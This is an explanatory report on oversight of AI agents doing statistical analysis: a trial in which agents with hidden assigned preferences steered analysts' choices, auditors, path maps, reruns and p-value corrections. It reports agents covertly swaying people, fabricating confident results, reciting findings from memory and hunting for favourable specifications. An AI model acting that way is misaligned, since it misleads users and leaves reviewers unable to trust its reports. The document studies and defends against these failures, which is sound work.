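For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, the agent made the best honest case for its assigned option. It had hidden instructions not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

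The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favored, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favored it than when their agent favored the alternative. Zhang and Coston report that 92% followed the agent on the measure of productivity, which determines what the whole analysis is about.

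Analysts without a strong preference might reasonably accept a suggestion, since both options were defensible. But the agent also influenced people who had already taken a side. They were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier choices, which an analyst who examined only its final advice would have missed. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four forks predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

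The analysts' accounts would have been of little help to a later reviewer. Most analysts correctly remembered what they had chosen, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who asks the analyst to explain the method may therefore hear the agent's reasoning and mistake it for the analyst's independent judgment.

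Neither option was a mistake, so the trial measured whether analysts deferred to a suggestion rather than whether they caught errors. They might have resisted a bad suggestion more often. They were also working for an invented client. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but this is a minor concern for an effect as large as 72 points.

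Working with an agent may still improve an analysis overall. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), states that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, so the analyses without AI must come from a separate comparison, and it is unclear from the article whether the two groups were similar. If the figures are right, experts who work with an agent make fewer mistakes but give up much of their influence over choices that have no right answer.

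### What an outside reviewer sees

An expert who had no contact with the agent can't have been swayed by it in conversation, but usually sees only a description of the final analysis. Miao and colleagues tested this kind of review on analyses by the agents they had given opposing beliefs. They picked 40, and three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged each one. The reviewers didn't know that an AI had done the work or which belief it had started from. They read a summary of the outcome, sample, covariates and statistical method, about as detailed as one in a published paper.

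At least two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error in 31 of the 40 analyses (78%). These included analyses from both sides of each question. The reviewers often disagreed, and each approved 69% of the analyses on average.

The reviewers may have been right to approve so many analyses, because an unusual specification can still be defensible. But they couldn't judge how each agent had arrived at its specification, because the summary described only one of the 100 that the agent had fitted. Reading the summary more closely would not have revealed the other 99, just as it would not have revealed a skipped check.

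### Showing the paths that the agent did not take

Software could show reviewers the alternatives to an agent's choices. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) proposes a grid in which each column is one complete analysis and each row is a possible choice, such as including gender as a covariate. Filled boxes mark the choices used in each analysis, and the estimates appear above the grid in order of size. Reviewers can see where the agent could have chosen differently and how much the result would have changed. They can also click on a choice to read the reasons for it.

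In a preregistered study, 48 people with some knowledge of statistics examined whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with estimates that ranged from negative to positive. Every participant saw a single analysis for one question and a map of analyses for the other. The map showed either all nine or only those with the lowest, middle and highest estimates.

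Before and after seeing the results, participants marked the relationship they thought most likely. The researchers then calculated the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final belief} - \text{initial belief}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial belief}}$$

If someone expects an effect of 0, sees an estimate of 10 and ends up believing the effect is 7, they have given the estimate a weight of 0.7. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the estimate and 1 if they had adopted it completely.

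When participants saw a map, they gave less weight to extreme results, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of the nine analyses. They reported that the map made the material and its presentation more demanding, but also that they put in slightly more of the kind of effort that helps people learn. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further benefit, so a small sample may be enough.

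When the researchers asked what they would do next, participants mostly stayed with the decisions the AI had displayed and rarely proposed a specific alternative of their own. This fits the argument about missing steps, since few of them seem to have had a list of other options in mind. But the researchers deliberately recruited people who lacked the expertise to build such a set of analyses themselves, and specialists might have suggested more.

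The study probably overstates how much a map would help in ordinary use. The single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine, because the researchers were testing whether people would anchor on an extreme result. In practice, an agent's result will often be closer to the middle, where relying on it does less harm. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the median isn't necessarily the right answer.

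The researchers told participants that the analyses came from an AI, but human experts had written the specifications for the *BLADE* benchmark. The study therefore tested whether people can use a good set of alternatives, not whether an agent can produce one. In the finance experiments, most human teams preferred to average relative changes, but the Claude agents and GPT-5.2 never did, so a map built from their runs would omit that method.

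A reviewer also can't use a map to find a check that every analysis left out. If all nine analyses treated 999,996 as a real income, the reviewer could easily mistake their agreement across nine columns of the grid for a robust result.

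## Can reruns and automated audits catch what a reader misses?

People who check an agent's analysis rarely have time to read the full record of its work, and they usually see only one attempt. Software can read the whole record and rerun the agent hundreds of times. Both approaches can expose problems that aren't visible in the finished report, but each misses certain kinds of error.

### Auditing the whole transcript

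Bertran and colleagues built an automated auditor after some agents in their pilot runs wrote confident reports about results they had made up, and others repeated the published soccer findings from memory instead of analyzing the data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a critical journal reviewer. It read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, so it could compare the numbers in the report with those the code had produced. It also scored each run on criteria such as whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and tested its method's assumptions.

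The auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs. The rejection rate was 21% to 23% for the neutral, skeptical and enthusiastic prompts, and 53% and 57% for the two prompts with instructions to find support for the hypothesis. The audit therefore removed many of the runs in which agents had searched for a favorable specification.

The remaining runs still disagreed, even about the direction of the effect on the television question. Approved runs with the two confirmation prompts still supported the hypotheses more often than the others. An auditor that judges each run separately can't prevent this. Someone could run an agent 20 times and report only the most favorable result, and all 20 runs might still deserve to pass.

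The scoring criteria give the auditor a list of expected steps that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Human reviewers often lack such a list. But the list is general, so it includes checking a method's assumptions but not looking for 999,996 in an income column. The auditor also failed to reliably catch some simple errors. In just under 1% of the analyses, the agent got the direction wrong, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when its estimate pointed the other way. The researchers corrected these verdicts with a program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction.

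Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of automated auditors an open question. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. With the neutral prompt, it rejected 5% of Sonnet's runs and 19% to 29% of the other models'. Sonnet may have done better work, but an auditor may also overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

Using another company's model to review the work doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 160 analyses by Claude agents, and it approved 137. Human experts reviewed 40 of the same analyses, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the experts on 28. A reviewer that approved everything would have agreed on 31. Like the experts, GPT-5.4 saw only a summary of each analysis, so it might have done better with the full transcripts.

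### Recovering choices from the code

To find out whether a result depends on a particular choice, a reviewer first has to know that the analyst made it. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) introduced software that finds these choices in the code of many analyses.

A language model first labels every line of each script as part of an analytical decision or as something else, such as loading a file. It then links each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it. Next, it merges decisions that do the same thing under different names. Finally, it groups the resulting options into forks, placing two options at the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script. An analyst can adjust for a player's position and also cluster the standard errors, so those choices belong to different forks. Treating skin tone as a five-point scale and splitting it into "light"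 and "dark" are alternatives at the same fork.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the soccer analyses from Bertran and colleagues' project, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to scripts from 19 of the original human teams. The software found 317 forks with 777 options. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses. Only 17 were both divisive and common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them. Among the agents, the choice of standard errors had the strongest link to the verdict, though this is only a correlation.

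A fixed list of forks isn't enough. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' decisions into 21 categories, but about a third of 1,120 decisions fit none of them. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the decision points in their shorter, curated list, but 60% of the most common decision points it found were missing from that list, including several that more than half of the analyses reached. A list can miss, for example, the choice to turn off all warning messages, which could hide signs that a calculation had failed. Two analyses that differ only at an unlisted fork will look identical, so a fixed list can make analysts seem to agree more than they do.

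Written reports are also incomplete. When the software read only the reports, it recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions had no matching statement in the report. In one comparison, this rate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading.

The software can reveal a skipped check if other runs performed it. For example, if 60 of the 204 agents looked for outliers, a reviewer could see that the other 144 did not. But if no agent looked for outliers, the software would have no code for that check to find, so it could not reveal the omission.

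Rare forks are also hard to count reliably. When the researchers repeated the final grouping on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. Common forks were stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one version also appeared in a second version built from scratch. The whole process cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis.

### Listing and testing the options in advance

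A map of what agents did doesn't show which options are defensible or what would have happened under the others. Gao and Xiao designed a pipeline to answer both questions for published papers. In their experiment with 150 agents, much of the computing had gone into repeating the same analyses, so the pipeline lists the forks once and then tests combinations of options. It starts with a paper's data and code, and separate agents carry out the steps:

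1. **Reproduce the result.** One agent records the paper's main claim, and a person reviews this record. Another agent then recreates the published estimate. If it fails, the pipeline stops.
2. **List the options.** An agent lists every plausible option at each fork, including ones it suspects are wrong. Each option has to use variables or files that exist in the data. The lists contained between 138 and 266 options per paper.
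3. **Validate the options.** A different agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It considers whether the option addresses the paper's question, suits the study's design and differs from the other options. It also chooses the method for calculating p-values.
4. **Estimate the results.** An agent writes and runs a program that tests combinations of approved options, usually between 100 and 250 of them.
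5. **Review the code.** Another agent checks the program against the approved options and recalculates three randomly chosen results. If it finds a serious error, the program goes back for correction.

Two more agents then look up what the authors wrote about the most influential forks and produce a report. The validating agent chooses the p-value method before any estimates exist, so it can't favor a method based on the result.

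The main measure is the survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{valid specifications with the published sign and } p < 0.05}{\text{all valid specifications}}$$

If 180 of 200 valid specifications have the same sign as the published estimate and 60 of those are also significant, the direction holds in 90% of specifications and the survival rate is 30%. Comparing survival rates across the options for an analytic choice shows how much that choice matters. In one paper, the conclusion survived in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so accepting the conclusion requires accepting the published definition.

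### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao tested ten papers from a leading management journal, which they kept anonymous. They chose three while building the pipeline, five at random and two because of their topic. The pipeline reproduced the main result of every paper. The table shows how often each conclusion held in their main assessment, which used Claude models, and in a repeat of the whole process with GPT-5.6-Sol. Papers D and F each have two rows because the pipeline scored two results from each paper separately.

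| Paper | Same direction (Claude) | Survival rate (Claude) | Survival rate (GPT-5.6-Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | – |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | – |
| F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% | – |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
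| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

The table omits GPT-5.6-Sol's figure for Paper F because that run covered only the secondary analysis and compared its estimates with the wrong published direction.

The assessment partly strengthened Paper A, since all 216 estimates pointed in the published direction. A normal robustness section can't show this because it reports only a few alternatives the authors chose. But the published analysis controlled for variables measured after the policy change it studied. Without those controls, the typical estimate was about half the published one.

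Paper C's result kept its direction but lost statistical significance. The treatment applied to whole geographic areas, but Paper C calculated its standard errors at a finer level, which overstated the amount of independent evidence. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150.

Paper H used random assignment, so the agents could redraw the assignment and see what the analysis found when there was no effect. The published specification still gave an average estimate about four-fifths as large as the reported one, because it was mostly measuring a difference that existed before the treatment.

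A high survival rate can also be misleading. In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications survived, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the studied action took place. A low rate doesn't prove that a conclusion is false either, because a real effect may not reach significance in a small study. The rate also counts each near-duplicate specification in full and leaves out any specification that no agent proposed.

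In five of the papers, the authors made an explicit statement about their analysis that the data didn't support. In one, they wrote that the results were similar without certain treated groups, but dropping those groups reduced the estimate to about zero. Gao and Xiao stress that such patterns don't show why the authors made their choices.

The review agents recorded five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major ones. One program labeled an invalid procedure a randomization test. Another contained a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but the real effect had contaminated it. Both errors would have produced believable numbers, and the review agents caught them before a person looked at the code. There is no count of the errors they missed.

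The ten assessments cost $553 in total, with a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper.

The pipeline also makes debatable choices. To test Paper A's estimates as a group, it compared them with estimates for invented policy dates. During the code review, it moved those dates farther from the real one because many of the comparison periods included the real date. The reason is good, but the change lowered the p-value for the typical estimate from 0.09 to 0.035. GPT-6-Astra later judged the whole procedure unsuitable for this paper.

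### Comparing one result with thousands of others

Miao and colleagues took a different approach and compared a reported result with results from many agent runs. Their method, the agentic bootstrap, gives some agents opposing beliefs and others none, and records every specification they try. It then calculates an m-value for the reported result:

$$m = 2 \times \min(\text{share of results at or below it},\ \text{share of results at or above it})$$

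An m-value measures how unusual a result is across other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how unusual it would be across new samples if the analysis stayed the same and there were no effect.

For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after an automated review. This collection cost about $100. One human analysis had a z-score of −12.2, far beyond the usual significance threshold of about −2. Its m-value was 0.03, and only about 1.5% of the agents' results were as strongly negative, so the finding was highly significant but unusual compared with the agents' results.

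Of 897 human specifications, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were random draws from the agents' collection. Among significant results, the share was 40% for humans and 16.7% for agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never used, so some results may look extreme only because people and agents prefer different methods.

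The m-value also depends on how the researchers prompt the agents. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration beliefs could make a strongly negative result look more ordinary, even with the same data. Newer models seem to respond less to assigned beliefs, which makes this way of producing varied analyses less useful.

The method is weakest when all the agents make the same mistake, because a report with that mistake will look typical and a correct one could look extreme.

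### Correcting a p-value for selection

An agent that picks its analysis after seeing the results can produce false positives. Gunsilius and colleagues correct for these by testing how much the agent's choice depends on the results.

Let $P$ be the p-value from one particular analysis, and let $S$ mean that the agent selects that analysis. If there is no real effect and the test is valid, the chance that $P$ is at or below any threshold $t$ is $t$. The reader needs a different probability, the chance of such a low p-value given that the agent selected this analysis. By Bayes' rule,

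$$\Pr(P \le t \mid S) = \frac{\Pr(P \le t)\,\Pr(S \mid P \le t)}{\Pr(S)} = t \times \lambda(t), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\Pr(S \mid P \le t)}{\Pr(S)}$$

The selection multiplier, $\lambda(t)$, is the rate at which the agent selects the analysis when the p-value is at or below $t$, divided by its overall selection rate. An agent that ignores the result has a multiplier of 1.

Suppose an agent reports $p = 0.03$ and has a multiplier of 2. Across 10,000 datasets with no real effect, the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower in 300. If the agent selects the analysis in 20% of all the datasets but in 40% of those 300, then 120 of its 2,000 selections have a p-value that low. The corrected p-value is 120/2,000, or 0.06, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

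The researchers have only one dataset, so they draw many smaller random samples from it. They run the agent's finished program on each sample, which is quick, and group the samples by whether the p-value is at or below the original. Then they rerun the agent from the beginning on some samples from each group and count how often it chooses the same analysis. In the immigration example with the fictional think tank, the multiplier was 2.42.

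The samples have to look like ordinary datasets, because an agent may change its behavior if something seems odd. In early tests, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain it, so the researchers updated the codebook for every sample. They also avoided sampling the same row twice, since an agent might notice the duplicates.

In one simulation, a simple program stood in for the agent so that the researchers would know the right correction. It ran six independent tests with no real effects and reported the lowest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The chance of reporting a significant result is

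$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times (1 - 0.95^6) \approx 22\%$$

The other simulations used real agents, including the ones that had found "significant" effects of an employment program that did nothing. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the correction lowered the high false-positive rates in their simulations to near 5%. But it takes a lot of computing. In the tests with real agents, each corrected result required at least 240 reruns.

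The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The user has to write the request before seeing any results. If the user looks at a result and asks for another attempt, the method can't replay the user's decision.
- The rows, or groups of rows such as all the records for one person, have to be independent. This rules out data such as daily market prices.
- The agent has to select the same analysis often enough for the researchers to measure the rate. With a very open request, it may rarely do so.
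- The agent's preference for favorable results has to be similar in the smaller samples and the full dataset.
- The agent has to write correct code, describe its analysis accurately and recognize when two analyses are the same.

The last assumption means the method can't find a missing data check. An agent that makes the same mistake whatever the results has a multiplier of 1, so its p-value stays the same.

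### When every run has the same blind spot

Agreement between runs is reassuring only if the runs are unlikely to share the same mistakes. Suppose an agent fails to check for missing-value codes in 30% of its runs, and each run is independent. The chance that ten runs all skip the check is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million, so at least one run would almost certainly expose the problem. If the agent never checks for these codes, every run will have the same mistake, and more runs won't reveal it. The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* calls this kind of error a silent failure, because the run finishes without an error message but gives a wrong result.

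Models from different companies can omit the same method. Neither the Claude agents nor GPT-5.2 ever used the one that most human finance teams preferred. That method is only an alternative to others, but hundreds of runs could omit a necessary check in the same way.

Asking an agent to list options might help, since it can include unusual methods without having to choose one. Gao and Xiao got long lists from their agents but didn't try this on the finance task, so we don't know whether the missing method would have appeared. They compared the lists with another model's, not with human experts'.

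That comparison did uncover a gap in Paper I. The groups had already been moving apart before the treatment, by almost as much as the reported effect. The Claude agents controlled for this trend in every specification, but GPT-5.6-Sol never listed that control as an option. The survival rate was 10% with the Claude agents and 46% with GPT-5.6-Sol, so someone who used only GPT-5.6-Sol would have thought the finding much more robust.

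The two models reached the same overall conclusion on six of the ten papers. In three of the four disagreements, they differed about how to calculate p-values. For Paper H, the Claude agents chose a test based on the random assignment, and no specification survived. GPT-5.6-Sol chose a different accepted method, and 38% survived. Even when the models agreed overall, their survival rates could differ widely, as with Paper J, so a single model's rate is not a precise measure of robustness.

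Gao and Xiao also report that the two models agreed on 66% of 334 options. They counted only options that appeared on both lists, so this figure doesn't measure how many options one or both models missed. GPT-6-Astra couldn't add the missing options, because it judged only those already on the list, and for just four of the papers.

The agreement Miao and colleagues found has a similar limit. When they rebuilt their collection of analyses with Codex instead of Claude Code, 93% of the human results were still classified the same way, as extreme or not extreme. This makes it less likely that the m-values reflect one model's habits, but the two collections could agree just as well if both left out the same human methods.

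Still, agents don't all miss the same errors, even when they come from the same company. In Gao and Xiao's pipeline, Claude Opus 5 caught serious errors in code that Claude Fable 5 had written. The agents also found problems in published papers that their authors had not mentioned. Using separate roles, models from several companies and human experts is therefore likely to catch more errors than rerunning one agent.

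Measuring how many errors reruns and automated audits still miss would require data with known errors. Gao and Xiao call for a benchmark that includes deliberately flawed analyses alongside sound ones. For example, a researcher could put 999,996 into a clean income column and count how often each method catches it.
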